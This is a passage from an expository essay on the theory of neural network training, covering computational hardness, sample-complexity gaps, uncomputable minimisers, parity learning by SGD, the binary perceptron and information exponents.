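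Pakman and co-authors reply that one should start from these uneven rates rather than from the volume of good parameters. A prior over parameters gives every function the network can compute a probability, which we can study without reference to test data. These probabilities are extremely uneven. Pakman and co-authors cite Pérez and co-workers (2019), who found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its shortest description gets longer. Mingard and co-workers (2025) found a similar decay with several measures of complexity. When they pushed the networks into a "chaotic" regime, the preference for simple functions weakened and generalisation got worse. On this account, good solutions take up a large share of the fitting set when the target is simple, because simple functions took up a large share of parameter space before any training.

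This explanation is better defined, and it connects directly to the bound for Guess and Check, where p is the probability that the prior gives to the target. But it assumes something about the task, namely that the target is simple in the same sense as the network's random functions. In the model with two inputs, if we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero, the draws that fit are densest at (½, ½), which gives the wrong output whenever x₂ differs from x₁.

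## Can good parameters exist that no algorithm can compute?

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that good networks exist for a wide range of tasks. If the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous target function on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the target throughout the region. For example, ten ReLU units can join eleven evenly spaced points on the curve x² between 0 and 1 with straight lines, with an error of at most 0.0025.

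Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) point out in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that the theorem gives little insight into how to compute such a network, or whether any algorithm can. An algorithm can fail because it runs out of time, because its examples contain too little information, or because the right weights depend on more digits of the data than it will ever read.

### Fitting a network of three units

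In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit. The hidden units read n inputs, each 0 or 1, and a unit switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds reproduce all the labels in a given list of examples. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

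The proof turns a colouring puzzle into training data. The puzzle gives some items and some groups of items, and asks for a way to colour each item red or blue so that no group has only one colour. Let the network have one input per item, and suppose for now that its output is on only when both hidden units are on. The training examples are:

- the input with no items, labelled "on";
- each input with a single item, labelled "off";
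- each input with exactly the items of one group, labelled "on".

Any weights that fit these examples give a colouring. Both hidden units are on for the empty input, so both thresholds are negative. Each item on its own must switch off at least one hidden unit, so we colour it red if it switches off the first and blue otherwise. A red item's weight in the first unit is at or below that unit's negative threshold. If a whole group were red, the sum of its weights would also be at or below the threshold, so the first unit would be off for the group, which contradicts the label.

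Conversely, a valid colouring gives weights that fit. The first hidden unit gets weight −1 for red items and n for blue ones, the second gets the reverse, and both thresholds are −½. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can colour items 1 and 3 red and item 2 blue. If we add the group {1, 3}, no colouring works, so no weights fit the seven examples. The full proof adds a few inputs and examples so that the output unit can't combine the hidden units in some other way.

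*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) cites a proof that even finding weights with close to the lowest training error is computationally infeasible in the worst case.

With real-valued outputs, exact training is probably harder still. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) asked whether any weights bring the total error down to a given threshold. They proved that answering this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Such problems form the class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. The result holds even for a network with one hidden layer, three outputs and no nonlinear step, trained on zeros and ones.

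The proof treats weights as the unknowns in equations such as x + y = z and xy = 1. The condition ab = 1 for the two-weight network has the second form. A few such equations can force weights to be irrational. For example, if ab = 1, c·c = 1 and b + c = a, then a must be ±1.618… or ±0.618…, and a computer that stores numbers in a fixed number of bits can only approximate these values.

Abrahamsen and colleagues are cautious about what their result means in practice. They designed an unusual, partly connected architecture to be hard to train, they assume exact arithmetic and an exact optimum, and they don't know whether getting within a small ε of the optimum is also hard. They suggest that their result explains why people train networks with gradients instead of the solvers that handle large NP-complete problems. The result may explain why those solvers fail, but worst-case hardness applies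 to gradient descent too, so it can't explain why gradient descent works.

### Allowing the learner to return any predictor

All these results concern finding weights for one prescribed network, but an engineer can use a bigger one. Livni and colleagues observe that fitting also becomes easy when the last hidden layer has at least one unit per training example, as in Cooper's construction. We can then choose all the earlier weights at random and train only the output weights, a convex problem that typically has a perfect solution. But they expect networks this large to overfit, so this makes it easy to reach the fitting set but not the good set.

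Researchers call learning "improper" when the learner may return any predictor that runs in reasonable time. Suppose a small two-layer network labels d-bit inputs from an unknown source. The network itself is a good predictor, and a moderate number of examples contain enough information to identify a good one. Livni and colleagues show that, even with improper learning allowed, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d finds a good predictor for every such network and source, under standard kinds of assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory. This holds for threshold, sigmoid and ReLU units, provided that the number of hidden units grows with d, however slowly, and the weights may be large enough.

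Public-key encryption gives the easiest version of the cryptographic argument to follow. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits, which produces as many examples as they like, each pairing an encrypted message with the bits it hides. If a small network can decrypt the messages, an algorithm that can learn any small network would learn from these examples to decrypt without the secret key.

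This answers the objection about fixed architectures, but it is still a worst case. Photographs of cats are not encrypted messages, and the theorem leaves open which realistic sources are easy. Different activation functions can help too. If every unit squares its input and the depth is fixed, Livni and colleagues show that learning takes polynomial time for any source, because the network is a polynomial with at most about d^s coefficients, where s is 2 to the power of the depth. With 100 inputs that is 100 million coefficients at depth two and 10¹⁶ at depth three, and they call this approach impractical. (Gradient descent can also fail where another fast algorithm succeeds, as with parity functions, but that is a separate matter.)

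### When the samples don't contain the answer

Unlimited computing time doesn't help a learning method if its data fit two very different targets. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, consider functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, that networks approximate well. For each of these functions and every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of the function everywhere, so a larger α means fewer weights are needed for a given accuracy. A learning method can evaluate the function at m points, without noise, and then do any computation. They ask how fast the error it can guarantee falls as m grows.

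For approximation by polynomials, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate as the number of coefficients, so methods can achieve the rate given by the existence theorem. For networks with three or more layers, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that no method can guarantee a largest error that falls faster than m^(−1/d), where m is the number of samples, however large α is. With d = 10 and α = 1, ten weights are enough for an error of 0.1, but a method needs at least about ten billion samples to guarantee that error, ignoring constants.

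A ReLU network with few weights can be zero everywhere except for one narrow bump. If the bump falls between the sample points, the data are the same as for the zero function. Any method then gives the same answer for both functions, and for one of them it is wrong by at least half the height of the bump. In d dimensions, m points leave gaps roughly m^(−1/d) wide, so the gaps are large when d is large.

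A narrow bump adds little to the average error, so the limits on average error are milder. Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that no method using m samples can guarantee a root-mean-square error that falls faster than m^(−3/2). Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, tightened the exponent from 3/2 to 1/2 + 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, cutting the guaranteed error tenfold therefore takes at least about 91 times as many samples, compared with 4.6 times under the older limit. They also extended the result to neural operators, which are networks that take functions as input and return functions, and which scientists use to solve differential equations. If the error must be small for every input function in a compact set, the best guaranteed error falls more slowly than any power of the number of samples.

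Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that these limits apply when all we know about the target is that networks can approximate it well. If we also know that the target is smooth, it can't have a sharp spike between the sample points, and classical methods have better rates. The result shows that a theorem about how few weights can approximate a function is no evidence about how many samples training needs, but it doesn't show that deep learning fails on the functions people care about.

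### When the minimiser jumps

An algorithm cannot always compute a minimiser, even with unlimited time and access to the data at any finite precision. One example is minimising u·w over a single weight w between −1 and 1, where u is a number from the data. If u is positive the minimiser is −1, if u is negative it is 1, and if u is zero every w is a minimiser. An arbitrarily small change in u can therefore move the minimiser by 2.

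Suppose the algorithm can't read u exactly, but for any n it can request a fraction within 2^(−n) of u. When u = 0, the replies may all be zero, and the algorithm must eventually stop and return some w. If the finest precision it requested was 2^(−n), the same replies would also have been valid for u = 2^(−n) and u = −2^(−n), where the right outputs are −1 and 1 respectively. Every w is at least 1 away from one of these outputs, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1.

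Randomizing the algorithm doesn't solve this problem. No output is less than 1 away from both −1 and 1, so the algorithm succeeds with probability at most 1/2 on at least one of the two inputs. An algorithm that keeps reading until it can determine the sign of u never stops when u = 0. If u is known to be at least 0.001 away from zero, the problem disappears, because reading u to a precision of 2^(−10) is enough to determine its sign.

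*Computability of Optimizers* (Lee, Boche and Kutyniok, 2023) proves a general version for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. Roughly, if arbitrarily close inputs have optimisers at least κ apart, no Turing machine can approximate the optimiser with an error below κ/2 on all inputs. In the example, κ is 2. The lowest value of u·w is −|u|, which is easy to compute, so an optimal value can be computable even when the optimiser isn't.

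Lee and colleagues add that an iterative method can converge to an optimiser without any computable rule for when to stop. If u = 10⁻⁹ and gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 1, it takes a billion steps to reach −1 and moves only 0.001 in the first million.

None of this matters if all we want is a low loss, because every w gives a value within 2|u| of the minimum, which is negligible when u is tiny. It may not matter for the network's behaviour either. For example, suppose we train f(x) = a·b·x, with both weights between −1 and 1, by minimising (ab − 1)² + u(a + b). The minimiser is (−1, −1) for positive u and (1, 1) for negative u, so no algorithm can compute it for every u, but both choices give f(x) = x. To show that no algorithm can compute a good network, a theorem has to be about the network's outputs and not only its weights.

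Another objection is that data on a computer are exact, so if u is a stored integer, a program can check its sign. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, report that the barrier for the imaging problems discussed below disappears on an idealised machine that works with exact real numbers. The barrier matters when stored numbers approximate quantities with endless digits, such as cosines, and the answer has to be right for the true quantities.

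### Fixed-size networks and tiny perturbations

Bastounis and colleagues build a jump of this kind into a classification task and prove theorems about outputs. The points are placed along a line, with correct labels that alternate between 0 and 1, and every point labelled 1 is raised off the line by a tiny height h. The correct label still depends only on the position along the line.

If h is 10⁻⁶, a network that multiplies the height by a million gets every label right. If h is zero, the network can't use the height and has to switch its output back and forth along the line. A ReLU network of fixed size can switch only a limited number of times, so with enough points it must get some labels wrong. An algorithm that reads the coordinates to finite precision can't always determine whether h is zero or just very small.

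Bastounis and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result in their Theorem 3.4. For a fixed network size, any randomised algorithm and any probability p below one half, there are training sets for which a suitable minimising network exists, yet with probability above p the algorithm misses that network's outputs on the training points by roughly a quarter or more. The theorem also covers approximate minimisers, so asking for less than an exact optimum doesn't remove the problem. They stress that local minima do not cause the problem.

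The same points show how an accurate network can be unstable. Lowering a lifted point by 10⁻⁶ changes the output of the million-fold network from 1 to 0, although the correct label stays the same. Theorem 2.2 covers data drawn at random from suitable sources, and with high probability three things hold together:

1. Some network of the fixed size fits all the training and test data.
2. Every network of that size, however someone trained it, makes mistakes on several of these points after the same tiny shift.
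3. A network of a different size is accurate on the data and stable around each point.

Training on deliberately perturbed examples can't help, because the second statement applies to every network of the fixed size. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the network's size has to change with the data, and that overcoming the instability requires a different method.

But engineers already use larger networks for larger datasets. Theorem 2.2 also requires the number of examples to exceed, up to an unspecified constant, the product of the hidden-layer widths, each plus one, raised to the power 3/2. That is about 32,000 examples for one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which is realistic, but a billion for two such layers and 10⁴⁵ for ten. Theorem 3.4 requires about 3 × 10³⁰ for the ten-layer network. Unless the constant is tiny, Theorem 2.2 doesn't apply to deep networks trained on real datasets,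 and Theorem 3.4 doesn't apply to the ten-layer one. The stability guarantee is also weak, because the radius it covers shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples.

### K digits, K − 1 digits and K − 2 digits

The best-known theorem of this type comes from medical imaging. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) studies the recovery of an image x from measurements y = Ax + e, where the matrix A describes the scanner and e is noise. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so many images fit the same data. A common remedy is to pick the image that minimises λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂. The first term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which favours images with few nonzero entries, and the second measures the misfit. The network is meant to map y to a minimiser.

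An image with two pixels and one measurement already shows the jump. In a closely related version of the problem, we minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + (1 + u)x₂ = 1. For small u, the minimiser is close to (0, 1) when u is positive and exactly (1, 0) when u is negative. These two pictures are far apart but have almost the same objective value, so a low loss here does not guarantee that a picture is close to the minimiser.

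The algorithm receives A and a finite set of measurement vectors, each to any precision 2^(−n) that it asks for, and has to output a network. "Algorithm" has a very broad meaning here. It includes randomised methods and even machines that could solve the halting problem, which no ordinary computer can do. Colbrook and colleagues first prove that a suitable network exists for every such training set. Then they prove that for every whole number K of at least 3, and every number L of training data, there is a class of problems for which all of the following hold:

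- No algorithm can produce networks with K correct digits on the whole class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm produces networks with K − 1 correct digits, but every algorithm that does so needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm produces networks with K − 2 correct digits from only L training data.

With K = 3, an error of 0.001 is impossible to guarantee, 0.01 is possible with no limit on the data, and 0.1 is possible with a single training datum. A training datum is an approximation of a measurement vector together with an approximation of A, so more data can mean the same measurement to more decimal places. In the two-pixel example, scaling the jump up or down moves the barrier, which suggests why it can occur at any digit. The condition numbers, which measure sensitivity to errors in the input, are at most 1, so these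 problems are not delicate in the usual numerical sense.

An experiment illustrates the first statement. Using a 19 × 20 matrix of cosines and 8,000 samples, the team tested two kinds of network on problem classes built for K = 1, 3 and 6. Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* reports errors of about 0.30 and 0.26 for K = 1, and 0.0030 and 0.0026 for K = 3, all above 10^(−K). Reading the input to 30 binary digits instead of 10 made almost no difference. The evidence for impossibility is the theorem, since testing two methods can't prove that every method fails.

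The proof constructs the class of problems specifically for each K, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular scanner has a barrier at the third digit. Boche and colleagues, who prove a related barrier for Turing machines, also limit their claim to imaging problems solved through this kind of minimisation. They can't rule out a completely new approach that avoids the barrier, though they think one is highly unlikely.

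### A condition that removes the jump

Colbrook and colleagues also found a condition under which an algorithm can compute good networks. It requires that no two sufficiently sparse images, meaning images with few nonzero entries, give nearly the same measurements unless they are nearly the same image. In its simplest form, there must be constants ρ < 1 and γ such that, for every vector v and every set Δ of at most s positions,

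‖v on Δ‖₂ ≤ ρ‖v off Δ‖₁/√s + γ‖Av‖₂.

In the two-pixel example, the vector v = (1, −1) is the difference between the two candidate pictures, and ‖Av‖₂ = |u|. With s = 1, the condition becomes 1 ≤ ρ + γ|u|. If ρ = ½ and γ = 100, then |u| must be at least 0.005, which keeps u away from zero, where the minimiser jumps. In the one-weight example, the promise that u isn't too close to zero plays the same role.

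When the condition holds, an image that nearly minimizes the objective is also nearly correct. The algorithm then produces a FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network), whose error is at most a constant times δ + e^(−n). Here n is proportional to the number of layers, and δ covers the measurement noise and how far the true image is from being sparse. For standard types of imaging measurement, suitable random sampling satisfies the condition with high probability.

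The team searched for small perturbations that would ruin the reconstruction. They easily found some that badly distorted the output of AUTOMAP, a published network for MRI. FIRENETs stayed stable under perturbations at least as large, and passing AUTOMAP's distorted output through a FIRENET repaired it. Stability alone is easy to get, since a network that always returns a blank image is perfectly stable. A standard network trained with added noise was also stable, but it almost erased a small detail of a kind missing from its training images.

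Colbrook and colleagues thus prove that a good network exists and give an algorithm that reaches it. The algorithm computes the weights from A and the assumed sparsity, and the network's layers copy the steps of an optimisation method. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent on example images.

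## Why does gradient descent fail on some problems whose solutions are simple?

Gradient descent can fail on a problem even when a small network can represent the solution and another algorithm can find it in a fraction of a second. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset S of the positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find S from labelled examples.

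A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can represent every parity. Let z be the sum of the bits in S, and write relu for the units' nonlinear step. For up to three bits, the label is

relu(z) − 2·relu(z − 1) + 2·relu(z − 2),

which equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for z = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each additional bit takes one more unit, and the output weights keep alternating between −2 and 2. So n hidden units are enough for any S.

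### Solving parity with linear algebra

An engineer who doesn't know S can find it by solving linear equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives one equation modulo 2. Suppose n = 3 and the examples are:

- 110 with label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1;
- 011 with label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1;
- 111 with label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂, because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is {1, 3}.

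This method, Gaussian elimination, takes on the order of n³ steps. It needs slightly more than n random examples because some add no new information. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) gives the number as n plus a term on the order of log n. For n = 30, there are about a billion subsets, and each wrong one agrees with a random example half the time. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below one in a thousand.

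### Why the gradient barely depends on the hidden subset

Let the label for a subset S be χ_S(x), which is −1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1, and +1 otherwise. Suppose the true subset is {1, 2} and the learner guesses {1}. The two parities agree when bit 2 is 0 and disagree when it is 1, so the guess is right half the time. The same holds for any two different subsets, so their parities are uncorrelated. A guess that gets 29 of 30 positions right is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip, and the learner can't tell from its accuracy that it is close.

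Now take any network f(x; θ) with the loss R_S(θ) = ½E[(f(x; θ) − χ_S(x))²], where E means the average over inputs. Its gradient is

∇R_S(θ) = E[f·∇f] − E[χ_S·∇f].

Only the second term depends on S. For a single parameter, that term is the correlation between χ_S and a fixed function g, the derivative of the network's output with respect to the parameter. The 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so they behave like perpendicular unit vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to at most E[g²], so their average over S is at most E[g²]/2ⁿ. Summing over the parameters gives

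variance of the gradient over S ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where G² is the average squared length of ∇f. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved this bound for squared error and for common classification losses. It holds at every θ and for every differentiable network, so extra width or depth doesn't remove the factor 2ⁿ.

For n = 30, 2ⁿ is about 1.07 billion, and the gradient typically differs from its average over all subsets by G/32,768 or less. At any given θ, it lies within G/1,000 of that average for more than 99.9 per cent of subsets. SGD has to estimate this difference from a batch of B examples, with a random error of roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the difference takes about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs. For n = 100, the difference is below 10⁻¹⁵·G, and ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about seven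 significant digits.

The bound concerns the gradient at one point. To cover a whole run, Shalev-Shwartz and co-authors cite a theorem in which the algorithm receives each gradient with a tiny error, far below machine precision. With this error, a gradient method needs a number of steps exponential in n to return a reasonable predictor. Bad local minima don't seem to contribute. The same problem arises when the label is a periodic function, such as a cosine, of a weighted sum of the inputs whose weights are large and hidden.

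### What happens when people train networks on parity

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, several times more than it needs to represent any parity. As n grew, the network's accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell, and around n = 30 it did not become visibly better than guessing in any reasonable time.

Their second experiment kept the architecture and changed the labels available in training. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the target was the parity of the slopes. One network trained on the parity alone, while the other also received the slope of each line as a label. The second network did much better after 2,500 steps than the first did after 20,000, and the gap widened as k grew, until the first made no progress.

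Training can also find a solution that fits the training data but fails on new data. Abbe and Sandon generated images on a 13 × 13 grid, colouring each square black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination can recover the rule from fewer than 200 such images.

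### Statistical queries and batch size

In the statistical-query model, a learner chooses a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the source to within a tolerance τ. It never receives individual examples. Computing a full gradient to limited precision amounts to making a set of such queries.

Parity is hard for every learner of this kind. The part of a query that involves the label is again a correlation between χ_S and a fixed function, and the squared correlations over all S add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² subsets have a correlation above the tolerance τ. For all the others, an answer that ignores S is within the tolerance, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. With n = 100 and a tolerance of one in a million, each query rules out at most 10¹² of about 10³⁰ subsets, and a learner may need about 10¹⁸ queries.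 The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses the exact label of each example.

Abbe and Sandon extended the argument to other classes of functions. They define the cross-predictability of a class as the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from it at random, which for parities is 2⁻ⁿ. Abbe and Sandon later proved that gradient descent with batch size m and Gaussian noise of size σ has an error of at least

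½ − (J/σ)·(1/m + cross-predictability)^(1/4),

where J measures the total gradient that the network would follow if its labels were random. If the batch is huge and the cross-predictability tiny, the error stays near one half, which is chance. With one example per step, the last factor is about 1, and the bound usually rules out nothing.

Gaussian elimination loses much of its advantage when some labels are wrong, because a few errors make the equations inconsistent. Researchers believe that learning parities from noisy labels is hard for every algorithm.

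### Sparse parities

The bound is weaker if S contains only k positions and k is small. For n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible subsets instead of about a billion. The same argument then bounds the gradient's variance by G²/27,405, so the gradient's typical dependence on S can be about 200 times larger than before.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 network configurations on sparse parities with n up to 30 and k up to 4. SGD found the solution within 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly like n^O(k), meaning n raised to a constant multiple of k, though the growth got steeper for larger n. This is near the statistical query limit, which is on the order of nᵏ for constant tolerance. They counted a configuration as successful if at least 5 of 25 seeds reached full accuracy with the best of four learning rates, so SGD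 could still fail on most seeds in a successful configuration.

In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and co-authors give evidence that SGD was not searching at random until it got lucky, though the pattern looks that way. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples SGD drew.

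The gradient explains the delay. Multiplying the label by a bit in S leaves a parity of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The on-off pattern of a randomly initialized ReLU unit correlates more strongly with the shorter parity, so the gradient is slightly larger for weights on the relevant bits. SGD amplifies this difference step by step before it affects accuracy. For a two-layer network whose width is exponential in k, Barak and colleagues prove that SGD succeeds with high probability using batches of n^O(k) examples.

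### Networks built so that SGD can learn parity

SGD can also learn full parities if we may choose the network and its starting weights freely. For any class of functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, Abbe and Sandon construct a network of polynomial size on which SGD with one example per step emulates that algorithm and becomes almost as accurate. The starting weights don't depend on the target, and the construction tolerates rounding of the weights and some noise in the gradients. Full gradient descent with that much noise fails on parity for every network of polynomial size and every choice of starting weights.

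*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (Welper, 2020) shows that if any algorithm can compute good weights for a network from the training data, a form of gradient descent can reproduce those weights after fewer than twelve layers are added to the network. The first step copies the labels into spare weights and switches the output to the added layers. Each further step simulates one step of the other algorithm, and a final step switches the output back to the original network, now with the computed weights. No gradient passes through the original network. In the compact version, the loss can rise during training, and the version in which it never rises needs layers large enough to encode every possible state of the machine that runs the algorithm.

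Both constructions encode another learning algorithm in the starting weights and use gradient descent to run it, so neither explains why ordinary training works. They do show that the claim "gradient descent can't learn parity" is incomplete, because whether it is true depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the batch size and the precision.

### The binary perceptron: many solutions, few within reach

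The binary perceptron has many solutions, whereas a parity problem with enough examples has only one, but those solutions can still be hard to find. The model is a single unit with n weights, each +1 or −1, that has to classify αn random patterns correctly. The ratio of patterns to weights, α, is called the constraint density. If we reverse the sign of every pattern labelled −1, the weighted sum for every pattern must be at least zero. The labels are random, so there is nothing to generalise, and the only task is to find weights that fit every pattern.

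In 1989 Krauth and Mézard predicted that solutions exist up to a density of about 0.833 patterns per weight. Ding and Sun proved the lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), and Huang proved the upper bound in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024). Both proofs relied on numerical conditions that others have since verified. So a unit with 1,000 weights can usually store up to about 833 random patterns. Well below this limit, the number of solutions grows exponentially with n.

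Algorithms that are proven to work do so only at much lower densities. Kim and Roche's 1998 algorithm works below a density of 0.005, and Li, Schramm and Zhou reached 0.1 in *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024). Jo and Lee reached 0.327, or 327 patterns for 1,000 weights, in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (2026). Their algorithm is online, meaning that it fixes the weights one at a time and never revises them. They also determined the exact density, which is below 0.367, beyond which no online algorithm succeeds reliably. Other methods may go further, including message-passing heuristics that have no proof, so the gap between 0.327 and 0.833 partly reflects the limits of what has been proved.

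### Isolated solutions and rare clusters

In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (2026) proved that almost every solution of the binary perceptron is isolated. At any fixed density where solutions exist, all but a vanishing fraction of them have no other solution that can be reached by changing at most a constant fraction δ of the weights. A rough calculation shows why close neighbours are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 weights and 3,000 patterns, and the weighted sums follow the positive half of a bell curve. Reversing one weight then pushes about 19 sums below zero on average, so the chance that it breaks no constraint is around e⁻¹⁹, or five in a billion. With only 10,000 weights to try, it is very unlikely that reversing any one of them gives another solution.

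An algorithm that improves its weights gradually has no obvious way to approach an isolated solution. Yet algorithms succeed at low densities, and Baldassi and co-workers proposed an explanation in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015). They used non-rigorous methods from physics and found extremely dense regions of solutions that simple learning rules can reach, though these regions contain only a tiny fraction of all solutions.

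*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proves a version of this for low densities. It shows that some cluster of solutions, connected by changes to one weight at a time, stretches across almost the whole space. An algorithm finds a solution in this cluster in time proportional to n². It sets most of the weights arbitrarily, then sets the rest in blocks, choosing each weight by a majority vote among the patterns with the lowest margins and using fewer patterns for each successive block.

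The other half of the explanation is that algorithms can't reliably find isolated solutions, which has been proved for two kinds of algorithm. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers "stable" algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the patterns change slightly. Such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84, and if it almost always finds some solution, that solution is almost never isolated. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) proves that for online algorithms the probability goes to zero as n grows. When such an algorithm reaches the last few weights, at most one choice of those weights gives an isolated solution, and the algorithm has to guess it.

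The volume hypothesis clearly gives the wrong prediction here. Guess and Check would almost always return an isolated solution, while practical algorithms return clustered ones. The difference can also affect generalisation. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) considers labels generated by a hidden binary perceptron instead of a coin flip. In that setting, the solutions that algorithms find tend to generalise better and have more neighbours than typical solutions.

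### The overlap gap property

Rare clusters explain why algorithms succeed at low densities, but not the density at which they start to fail. In a symmetric variant of the model, every weighted sum must lie between −κ√n and κ√n. In *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022) point out that this variant has large clusters at every density below the limit, including densities far above those that known algorithms reach.

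The overlap of two solutions measures how many weights they share. A problem has the overlap gap property if no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, so any two are either very similar or very different. This gap can rule out stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input does. When such an algorithm is run repeatedly while its patterns are gradually replaced with fresh ones, the overlap between its first and current outputs starts at its maximum and ends low. Because each change moves the output only slightly, the overlap must at some point fall in the forbidden range, and those two outputs cannot both be solutions. The argument requires the gap to hold between solutions for related sets of patterns as well, and the strongest results rule out certain groups of m solutions instead of pairs.

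For small κ, solutions of the symmetric model exist up to a density of about 1/log₂(1/κ), while the best proven algorithm works up to a constant times κ². With κ = 0.01, the exact limit is about 0.14 and κ² is 0.0001. Gamarnik and colleagues prove that the gap for groups of solutions starts at a density of order κ²·log₂(1/κ), only a logarithmic factor above the density the algorithm reaches. Beyond that point, stable algorithms fail. Other work has shown that many standard methods, including low-degree polynomials, shallow circuits and approximate message passing, are stable on similar problems. Gamarnik and colleagues also prove that online algorithms fail at sufficiently high densities.

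*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) uses a "branching" version of the property, which gives exact thresholds for Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the input. These algorithms succeed where the solutions contain a densely branching tree. This tree is a precise version of the idea of a rare dense cluster.

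An unstable algorithm can succeed despite an overlap gap. Gaussian elimination is unstable. In the three-bit example, changing the label of 111 from 0 to 1 changes the solution from {1, 3} to {2}, which reverses the answer for all three positions.

### Which targets SGD learns, and how fast

Recent theory predicts how many examples SGD needs for targets between a simple linear rule and a full parity. Much of it concerns single-index models, where the input x has d coordinates drawn from a bell curve and the label is f(u·x) for a hidden direction u. We can write f as a combination of a constant and the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated for such inputs. The information exponent p is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero coefficient. It is 1 for f(z) = z³, which equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, but 3 for f(z) = z³ − 3z.

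The exponent matters because a random starting direction has an overlap of only about 1/√d with u. The part of the gradient that points towards u is proportional to this overlap raised to the power p − 1. With d = 10,000, the overlap is about 0.01, so this part is on the order of 1 for p = 1 and 0.0001 for p = 3. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) restates a result of Ben Arous and co-workers that SGD using each example once needs about d^(p−1) examples when p is above 2. For d = 1,000 and p = 3, that is about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

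As with parity, changing the algorithm can change the result. The label z³ − 3z is above 2 only when z is above 2, and below −2 only when z is below −2. If we set all labels between −2 and 2 to zero, the remaining labels have the same sign as z, and the exponent drops from 3 to 1. The lowest exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve is called the generative exponent. For polynomials it is at most 2, and algorithms that transform the labels need only about d examples. SGD can get a similar benefit by reusing batches or changing the loss. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate can also determine whether the original exponent or the generative exponent applies.

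If the label depends on several hidden directions, SGD can find them one after another. The information leap exponent, which *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines for Gaussian inputs, is the largest degree that SGD must overcome in any one stage, given the directions it has already found. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because SGD can find x₁ from the first term, then use it to find x₂ from the second, and then use both to find x₃ from the third. Adding easier terms to a hard target can therefore make it much easier to learn, as the slope labels did in the experiment with lines.

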